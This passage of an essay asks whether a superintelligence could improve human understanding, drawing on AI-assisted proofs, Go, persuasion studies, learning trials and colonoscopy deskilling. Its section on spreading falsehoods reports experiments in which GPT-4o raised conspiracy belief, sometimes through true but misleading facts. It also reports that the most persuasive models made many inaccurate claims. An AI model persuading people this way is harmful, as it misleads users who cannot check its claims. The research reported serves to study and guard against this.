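The mathematician David Bessis made a related argument before the autumn results. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) distinguishes "official" mathematics, the formal deductions from axioms, from "secret" mathematics, the intuition that lets people do it. Bessis describes one of his own best theorems as easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding those definitions, which other mathematicians later used in a 700-page book.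 On this view, someone who receives the theorem without the ideas behind it has missed most of what is valuable.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) agrees with much of this but thinks it can be taken too far, because knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof is ugly. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be glad to know the answer, but he wouldn't consider the work finished until he understood it.

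Idrissi's position seems right, though "empty triumph" is too harsh, since other mathematicians can now build on the Riemann hypothesis with confidence. Having more proven theorems doesn't make anyone a better mathematician, but understanding the proofs might. If the Riemann proof improved people's thinking, mathematicians would use its ideas to solve other problems themselves.

### Getting machines to explain their proofs

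An optimist would expect AI to supply the understanding as well. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Letovsky suggests that an unreadable proof may have an equivalent version that is shorter and clearer. Letovsky's 1980s thesis, on how people understand computer programs, described software meant to make programs easier to follow in a similar way, by finding familiar patterns and replacing each one with a short name.

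Suppose that a 200-line argument appears 1,000 times in a proof, with small changes each time. Those copies take up 200,000 lines. If the author proves the general version once and then refers to it in a single line whenever it comes up, they need only

200 + 1,000 = 1,200 lines

which is about 170 times shorter. To fit 17 million lines into a 1,000-page book with 40 lines a page, someone would have to shorten the proof about 425 times. We don't know whether that is possible, but Alpöge's remark about unnecessary material is encouraging.

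A very compressed proof can be harder to follow than a longer one with examples, so shortening a proof doesn't necessarily explain it. Letovsky accepts that there may be criteria besides size, though he expects size to matter a good deal.

Idrissi finds that today's models are poor at this kind of writing. They spend several paragraphs on elementary details while hiding the key point "in a turn of phrase". One likely reason is that it is harder to check whether an explanation has made a person understand than to check a proof. A computer can check proofs automatically, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts. A superintelligence might predict whether an explanation will work accurately enough not to need such a check.

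A readable proof can also differ from the one a computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that compares two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the version written in Lean, which the computer checked, doesn't correspond to the one written for people. Someone who studied the readable version might therefore learn an argument that the computer never checked.

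### People who have absorbed a machine's mathematics

Mathematicians started work on the Riemann proof straight away. By early December, the number theorist Jack Thorne had given a talk on it to a nearly overflowing lecture theatre in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years, Torres reports. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked the Riemann proof as the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. The most digested was a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids.

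In an older case, people made a computer's proof easier to understand. In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether three simple equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians failed to solve the problem for decades. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved that the equations were enough. The proof was short but made of long strings of nested symbols. Bernd Dahn published a version with a clearer structure in 1998, and Louis Kauffman later rewrote the argument in a notation of nested boxes that made it easier to follow.

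In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of the knot's geometry. It did far better than chance, so the signature had to be connected to the geometry. The mathematicians then checked which measurements affected the predictions most, and found that three mattered much more than the rest. From this they guessed a formula, found exceptions to it, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The network hadn't proved anything, but it helped them find a new theorem and understand why it was true.

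### Why the Go players improved

The Go players could use a program to check their own moves. From March 2016 they could study several of AlphaGo's games against Lee, but Choi and colleagues found that the players' openings improved only after Leela's release 11 months later, when they could enter any position into a program. The comparison is imperfect because a few published games offer much less to learn from than a program does, but it still suggests that people learn more from a machine that responds to their mistakes than from a record of its best work.

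Professionals who studied the program then had to play for prize money without it. One who had only watched the program would have lost to one who had practised. The proof checker Lean, by contrast, checks a proof the same way whether or not its author understands it, so a mathematician can publish a machine's theorem without learning to do anything new.

The ideas were also small enough to learn separately. A new corner pattern takes eight moves, the network's hint about knots involved three measurements, and McCune's proof was short. Tao found on a first look that the Riemann proof draws on large parts of modern number theory, so a reader may need years of preparation before starting on its new ideas. Someone would first have to break it into pieces that people could use separately.

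Another reason to be careful with the comparison is that the Go players had nearly three years with the programs before Choi's data end, while the number theorists have had about two weeks. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by AlphaGo that astonished commentators in its second game against Lee. Go players went on to learn a great deal from programs like AlphaGo, and mathematicians may do the same.

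Mathematicians can already get the kind of feedback that helped the Go players. On the day Alpöge announced his result, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. One expert had already spent months on it, but readers using AI models reported problems to Vakil within about eight hours. Learning where an argument goes wrong is often more useful to a mathematician than seeing someone else's finished proof.

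A Go program can grade every move within seconds. A superintelligence could give equally quick feedback in any subject where it could judge an answer without waiting for real-world results, such as mathematics, programming or translation. In medicine or politics, it might have to wait years to find out whether some of its advice was right.

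## What persuasion can add

Quick feedback only helps a learner who accepts and acts on it. Some of the grandmasters noted AlphaZero's move and then played the one they were used to, and many pupils with an AI tutor hardly opened it. Persuasion might help by correcting false beliefs, weakening habits such as rationalising, and getting people to practise, sleep and persist.

### Correcting a false belief

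Conspiracy theories are a hard test of persuasion because many psychologists thought that believers didn't respond to evidence. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

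The journal *Science*, which published the study, later attached a warning to it. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper and the analysis used different rules for screening participants, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026 and still report a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

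The original team has also repeated the result. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 people. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, a drop of 18%. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something else.

The first experiment tested why this works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time:

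| What changed | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The AI had to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| People thought of the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. The groups were too small to reliably detect differences under about 6 points, so friendliness or length may still matter a little. Who supplies the evidence doesn't seem to matter much either. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much.

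In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), similar conversations reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans. Appealing to their values worked about as well as giving only information. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can also counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging.

These people were wrong partly because no one had properly answered their own reasons. Few human experts know enough to do that for whatever theory a stranger brings up, but a superintelligence could do it in any subject. Even so, only 23% of the people who leaned towards their theory in the GPT-5.2 experiment ended up leaning against it. A scientist who has built a career on a mistaken assumption may be harder to persuade because her reasons are better, or easier because she is used to weighing evidence, but no one has tested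 this.

### What makes an AI persuasive

Political opinions are less tied to facts, but information seems to matter most in changing them too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than 1 point, and telling moral stories or using other techniques from psychology worked less well than giving facts. About 40% of the effect remained a month later.

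Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other methods. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A superintelligence would know far more true and relevant facts than GPT-4o, so it might not have to choose between being accurate and being convincing.

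It is less clear how much more persuasive it would be. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points. If that continued, a million times as much would add only

6 × 1.6 ≈ 10 points

This is a crude guide, because the trend disappeared among the AI companies' own finished models, and a superintelligence might find methods that none of these models used.

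AI already persuades better than the best people, mostly because it is faster. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once.

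Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They began to use more facts but didn't become significantly more persuasive. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters tied with it. So unlike the Go programs, this AI could teach the experts little, because they couldn't copy its main advantage, which was writing long replies quickly. A superintelligence couldn't increase that advantage much, since a person already needs more than a minute to read 294 words.

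### Judging the next claim

Someone who drops one false belief has gained some knowledge, but may be no better at spotting the next falsehood. In the 2024 study, people also became more doubtful about conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. Their judgement may have improved, or they may just have become more dismissive of such theories in general.

The second possibility is a real danger. Several teams have built games that teach players the tricks behind fake news, and players usually rate fake stories as less reliable afterwards. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed the data and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of true stories as well, without getting better at telling true stories from fake ones.

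The conspiracy experiments don't show a change in people's general approach to evidence either. About 12 days after the 2024 conversations, participants rated their agreement with statements such as one that puts a person's beliefs above any evidence against them. Costello and colleagues found that people whose beliefs the AI had challenged were no more open-minded on this measure than people who had talked about something else. Self-reports are weak evidence, but a short argument about one topic probably doesn't change how people think about other topics.

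Teaching people a method works better. Professional fact-checkers soon leave an unfamiliar website to read about it elsewhere. In 2022 Sam Wineburg and colleagues reported that six lessons on this habit made American high-school students better at judging online sources. Like the short course in probability, the lessons taught a method that students could apply to new claims.

### Rationalising

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, suggested improving people's thinking by disabling obstacles that are built into the brain, such as rationalisation, which means starting with a conclusion and then looking for reasons to support it. People often do this without noticing. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice the swap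 and explained why they had chosen the face they had been given. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

Training alone probably can't disable rationalisation the way someone might switch off a circuit, because no one knows which circuit that would be. Feedback from a brain scanner couldn't target it either, since the scanner's operators would first need to recognise rationalising in the brain activity.

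Training can weaken the habit, however. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies that pointed to opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better. Asking people to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but the bias largely disappeared when people had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

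People can sometimes apply a lesson without a reminder. In a study published in 2019 by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge, 290 graduate students played a training game about the tendency to look only for evidence that supports one's view. They also worked on a business case based on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which the right answer depended on looking for data against the obvious choice. No one told them that the case was related to the game. Students who played the game before the case were less likely to get the case wrong than those who played it afterwards. The timetable decided who trained first, so this is slightly weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

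A superintelligence could go much further than one game. It could notice when someone questions the sample size of a study she dislikes but not of one she likes, and point this out within seconds, hundreds of times a year. She would get the kind of feedback the Go players had, but on her reasoning. I expect this would help a good deal, but there is no evidence that anyone has trained themselves to stop rationalising completely.

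The habit of rationalising may also have benefits that a person would miss without it. Someone who can always find a reason for what they did may keep friends and win arguments more easily. Evolution could therefore have favoured rationalising even though it leads people to false conclusions, which would explain why it is so common and so hard to get rid of.

### Practice, sleep and persistence

Persuasion could matter even more for getting people to do the practice that teaching can't replace. If a skill takes 600 hours of practice, someone who gives up after 50 won't acquire it, however good the lessons are. Someone who completed the 600 hours only because a machine kept encouraging them would still have the skill after the encouragement stopped.

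AI can get people to act, not just agree. In the last of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. But people can donate on impulse, while learning the violin requires deciding to practise nearly every day for years.

Lasting habits are much harder to produce. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported on 54 four-week programmes that used messages, reminders and small rewards to encourage more than 61,000 gym members to exercise. Nearly half of the programmes worked while they lasted, raising weekly visits by 9 to 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. A superintelligence could continue beyond four weeks and try a new approach with each person when the old one stopped working, though we don't know how long people would keep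 listening to it.

Sleep is a more promising target, because many people neglect it without realising how much they lose. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues found in 2003 that two weeks of sleeping six hours a night or less could harm attention and working memory as much as one or two nights without any sleep, yet the participants felt only slightly sleepy. Communication alone can help some of these people. In 2017 Daniel Freeman and colleagues gave British students with insomnia an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change the habits and worries that keep them awake. Their insomnia improved considerably more than that of students who had no course, although many dropped out.

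Better sleep mostly restores abilities a person already has, so someone who sleeps well has little to gain from it. Practice can improve a person's abilities further than that.

### The same methods can spread falsehoods

The main objection to all this is that a learner who knows less than her teacher can't easily tell whether she is becoming better or worse informed. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version had about the same effect. Belief in other conspiracy theories moved in the same direction, so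 a change that spreads to other beliefs isn't necessarily an improvement.

In the first two experiments, people even rated the AI's arguments more highly when it promoted the theory. The truth did have one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. But that wouldn't help an individual learner, who can't tell which group she is in.

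People's sense of what is credible doesn't solve the problem. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) found that the perceived credibility of ChatGPT's answers about the climate depended mainly on the reader. People who already accepted the scientific consensus trusted the answers more.

### Checkable sources

One reply is that the teacher can give sources for the learner to check. This works well when a claim is easy to look up. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong, and that tools for checking its claims could make them more sceptical.

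But someone can check every sentence and still end up with a false belief. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points instead of about 12, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against them. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. The remaining 4.6 points came largely from true but misleading facts. For example, an AI could truthfully say that the US Army once sprayed bacteria over San Francisco as a test, and leave out that the trails behind aeroplanes are mostly ice. A rule against lying wouldn't prevent this, and it would also need someone to decide what is true. *Truthful AI* (2021) warns that every method of deciding will make mistakes.

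The learner can also check the teacher's record. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in 2001 that a person who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens when the astronomer said it would. A learner could test a superintelligence in the same way on many predictions, and in mathematics she could rely on a proof checker. A good record is strong evidence that the teacher knows the subject, but weaker evidence that the teacher is being honest about a question whose answer no one can check.

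### Competing advisers

A learner could also ask a second AI to criticise the first. One participant in the conspiracy experiments began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered it to 10%.

Participants recovered quickly from a false argument, which is encouraging. But the researchers told them that the first AI had misled them, and the honest AI spoke last, so they may simply have believed whichever AI they heard most recently.

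A better test has the two sides argue at the same time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they hadn't read. Two AI debaters with access to the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. So people can sometimes pick the better argument even when both debaters know more than they do.

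However, every question could be answered from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Two advisers would be less useful on a question in economics where the evidence is ambiguous and each can find facts to support its side. They might also make the same mistake, especially if they learned from the same data, and then their agreement would be little evidence that they were right.

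### Consent to the goal

The last reply is that persuasion is acceptable if the learner has agreed to its goal. This argument works best when the goal is motivation. Someone who asks a machine to make her practise the piano every day knows what she is asking for and can easily tell whether she has practised. The machine also needn't hide that it is persuading her, since telling people that an AI would try to change their minds made little difference to how much it changed them.

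Consent protects a person much less when the persuasion is about her beliefs. She can ask a superintelligence to convince her of whatever is true about nutrition, but her request doesn't help her check whether what it convinced her of is true. A very persuasive superintelligence could also change a person's goals. Someone who wanted help with her chemistry exam might, a year later, sincerely want to give up chemistry, and she would consent to that too. To guard against this, she could write down her original goal before the lessons start, and later ask a friend who hasn't talked to the superintelligence whether she still seems to be pursuing it for good reasons.

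## How to test whether the person has improved

A friend can judge whether someone still has good reasons for studying chemistry, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a superintelligence has made her any better at it. The researchers would go through seven steps:

1. They write down which ability should improve and how they will measure it. Otherwise they could give 20 tests afterwards and report only the one that went well. They also keep the questions secret from the superintelligence, which could simply teach the answers.
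2. They test everyone before the lessons. People who start ahead usually finish ahead, and without a first test that can look like the result of good teaching.
3. They assign people at random to the machine or to a comparison group. Volunteers may be keener than other people and might have learned more anyway. The comparison group also shows how much people improve just by taking the test twice.
4. They take the machine away for the final test, so that they don't measure its ability instead of the learner's.
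5. They wait weeks or months before giving that test. People soon forget much of what they know at the end of a lesson.
6. They include tasks that the machine didn't teach. Otherwise they might mistake a narrow skill, like S.F.'s memory for digits, for a general improvement.
7. They give the comparison group the best ordinary teaching, for the same number of hours. Almost any lessons look good next to none.

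### A worked example

Suppose a learner scores 50 out of 100 before the lessons and 80 while using the machine. Two months after losing access to it, she scores 55. Over the same period, the comparison group goes from 50 to 53.

- Gain with the machine: 80 − 50 = 30
- Gain without it: 55 − 50 = 5
- Gain without it, beyond the comparison group's: 5 − 3 = 2

The learner and machine together gained 30 points, but the machine's teaching added only 2 points to what she can do alone. If a third group had excellent human tutors and went from 50 to 57, the machine would also be a worse teacher than the tutors.

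For one person, 2 points could easily be luck, so researchers need groups. If the standard deviation is 10, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

16 × (10 / 2)² = 400

That gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points. Larger gains are much easier to detect. If a superintelligence raised people's unaided scores by 2 SD, a study with fewer than ten people in each group would probably be enough to show it.

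Most data on AI use can't show whether people have improved. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that AI companies' records of millions of conversations show what people produced with the AI, but not what they could do later without it.

### What happens when researchers skip a step

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why the first test matters. Two groups worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group could use GPT-5, which would give the answer to anyone who asked. Everyone then did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%.

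However, Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could solve three without knowing anything about fractions. This excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. In a second experiment, the researchers chose whom to exclude using a test given before anyone used the AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

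The second experiment also shows why it can be misleading to compare people who chose for themselves how to use a machine. Those who asked the AI for hints later solved 76% of the problems, and those who asked for answers solved 65%. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither of these last two groups had help from the AI, so the difference between them must come from the kind of people they were, or from chance. The same could be true of the difference between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers, so it doesn't show that hints are better.

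Without a comparison group, a harmful tool can seem to work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some of them could pay for AI help. Those who could get it cheaply increased their average reward by 1.32 between the first phase and the last, while people without AI increased theirs by 1.95. The difference between the groups is small enough that it could be due to chance.

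Testing people without the machine also requires supervision. Fan describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning website. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could answer. Their results improved without supervision but got worse in supervised tests. Rismanchian, the study's first author, told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

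A test straight after the lesson can also make a machine look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning and tested people at once, so some may have done badly because of annoyance or a lost rhythm that would soon pass. The few studies that tested people later have found effects in both directions. According to Fan, in one trial with 211 students, access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another, with 120 students, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test after 45 days.

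### Practice with and without guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial of this kind. It took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, with nearly a thousand mathematics students in about 50 classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

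Only the practice differed. Some classes had just their notes and textbook. Others had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. A third set of classes had a guarded version of the same chatbot, which had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and whose instructions were to give hints but never the full answer. These were the average scores, after adjusting for differences such as the previous year's grades:

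| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower (5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD) than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the guarded chatbot did about as well as those with no AI.

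The unrestricted chatbot got the practice problems right only about half the time, so it might have taught students bad methods. To check, Bastani and colleagues looked at the exam problems that matched the practice problems it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. The students did no worse on these than on the rest, which suggests that they hadn't absorbed its reasoning. They most often asked it for the answer, and probably copied what it gave them. A chatbot that was always right wouldn't stop students from copying, and might make copying more tempting.

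This trial followed most of the seven steps. But the exam came in the same session as the practice and covered very similar problems, so it didn't measure what students remembered months later or whether they could apply it elsewhere. The guarded chatbot more than doubled assisted scores without measurably improving what students could do alone, which shows how misleading assisted scores can be.

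Stopping students from copying is only a first step towards teaching them. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 adults practised responding to people with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. The learners did all the work themselves, as they would with a good human tutor, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures.

### Why learners misjudge their own progress

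People often don't know how much they have learned, so asking them can't replace a test, even though it would be much easier. In the Turkish trial, students with the unrestricted chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't notice that they had learned less. Students with the guarded chatbot wrongly thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it.

Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found a similar mistake in physics classes at Harvard. Half of the students had a polished lecture while the other half worked on the same material actively, and the groups swapped for the next class (Harvard Gazette, 2019). Students felt they had learned more from the lectures but scored higher after the active classes. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method* explains that students took the extra effort of active learning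 as a sign that they were learning badly.

People tend to judge how much they are learning by how easily the lesson is going. *Learning versus performance* (2015) points out that performance during a lesson is often a poor guide to what will last. In 2008 Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork showed people paintings by various artists, either grouped by artist or mixed together. Most people became better at recognising an artist's style when the paintings were mixed, yet most believed that grouping had worked at least as well. Grouping feels like learning because each painting looks familiar after the last.

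Learners sometimes judge correctly how much they have learned. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more from active sessions than from lectures, possibly because years of study had made them better judges. But a superintelligence could probably explain almost anything so smoothly that the listener felt she understood it. Her opinion would then be very weak evidence that she did, until she had tried to solve a problem or explain the idea herself.

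### Whether experts lose their skills

Professionals who use AI may lose skills they have or fail to learn new ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin that found evidence of the second. In the trial, 52 software developers had to learn something new, some of them with AI. The AI users later scored 17% lower on a test without AI, and they hadn't finished the work significantly faster.

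The evidence that experts lose old skills comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% on days without it in the three months after.

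The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many of the examinations in the study. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they had it. That would be odd if the AI helped and the doctors had become worse only at working without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

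A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but the improvement didn't last. After adjusting for differences between patients, they did about as well afterwards as they had at the start.

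With so few doctors, this isn't conclusive. The results for the experienced group are still compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as bad as in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that doesn't include the Norwegian trial, calls the evidence of lost skill a "signal" from one study. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of another colonoscopy study reassuring. None of this evidence shows what happens to doctors who use AI for 20 years. A test of a superintelligence's pupils should therefore also cover skills they had before they met it.

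### If the machine is part of the mind

The procedure depends on taking the machine away, and some philosophers would say this is like testing a person with part of her mind missing. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because it does the same job for him as memory does for Inga and it shouldn't matter where the information is stored. This view is called the extended mind thesis. If a superintelligence can be part of someone's mind in the same way, the learner in the example really did gain 30 points.

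*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) uses "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, and "enhancement" only when the person's own functioning changes. A calculator gives people the right answer to a hard multiplication without making them better at mathematics, so it augments them but doesn't enhance them. In the example, the 30 points are augmentation and the 2 points are evidence of enhancement. Under the extended mind thesis, which Erler and Müller note is controversial, the calculator can enhance people too.

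The thesis fits a superintelligence badly, even if it is right about notebooks. Erler and Müller list three conditions that Clark sets for an outside resource to be part of a person's mind: it is reliably available and she typically uses it, she accepts its information more or less automatically, and she can easily get that information when she needs it. By the second condition, a superintelligence would be part of the mind of someone who believed everything it told her, but not of someone who checked its reasoning first. It would be strange if thinking critically about a machine's advice meant a person had improved less. Otto also wrote his notebook himself, while a superintelligence does its own reasoning and may have its own aims.

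Anyone who still wants to score the person and the machine together should also test the machine alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors scored 74% on difficult diagnoses without AI and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If a learner scores 80 with a superintelligence's help on a test where it would have scored 95 alone, she lowered the score.

The objection does show that "unaided" shouldn't mean without any tools. People will still have pencils, paper and ordinary software, so a fair test could allow them, as long as both groups have the same ones. Notes are a harder case, because a learner who brings a page of her own still has to know how to use it, but a thousand-page handbook written by the superintelligence would give her much of its help during the test. Researchers could test people with and without their notes and report both scores.

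### When unaided ability matters

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the person has improved. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who wants a good pension but has no interest in investing. He can reasonably leave his savings to an adviser, human or artificial, and accept that he will never become a good investor.

Pilots can't take that attitude to flying, because they have to take over when the autopilot fails. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to use the autopilot less for this reason. People who have to check a machine's work also need skills of their own. Sánchez cites experiments in which doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. A superintelligence might make far fewer mistakes, but people would have less practice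 at catching them.

Knowledge that people can use without help also helps them learn more. A physicist who had to ask a machine about each part of a hard argument, instead of relying on the chunks in her memory, would soon lose track of the whole. She also wouldn't know to ask about a connection she had never noticed.

Erler and Müller worry most about moral choices. Someone who always followed a machine's ethical advice, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of themselves. Erler and Müller prefer a machine that asks questions and makes the person work out an answer. To test whether this had worked, a researcher could give the person a new dilemma a few months later, without the machine, and ask them to defend their choice against objections.

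## What it would do to the rate of progress

If people insist on making some decisions themselves, as Erler and Müller want them to do with moral choices, everything that depends on those decisions has to wait for them. A superintelligence might do the rest of the work so quickly that the human decisions take up nearly all of the time. Better teaching could then speed up progress by helping people make those decisions faster.

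Suppose a research project used to take 1,000 working days, and people still have to do 100 days of that work themselves. Machines do the other 900 days' work 1,000 times as fast, in 0.9 days. The project now takes

0.9 + 100 = 100.9 days

so it goes 9.9 times as fast as before. If lessons from the superintelligence make people 1.3 times as fast at their part, they need about 77 days and the project goes 12.8 times as fast. If people become twice as fast, it goes 19.6 times as fast.

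The general formula is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − h)/s + h/k)

Here h is the human-dependent share, the fraction of the original working time spent on steps that only people can do or are allowed to do. People do those steps k times as fast as before, and machines do everything else s times as fast. Computer engineers call a version of this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can speed up a program only so much if part of it has to run on one processor.

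With machines that work 1,000 times as fast, the overall speed-up would be:

| Human-dependent share | People no faster | People 1.3 times as fast | People twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 12.8 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 91 | 115 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 566 | 667 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

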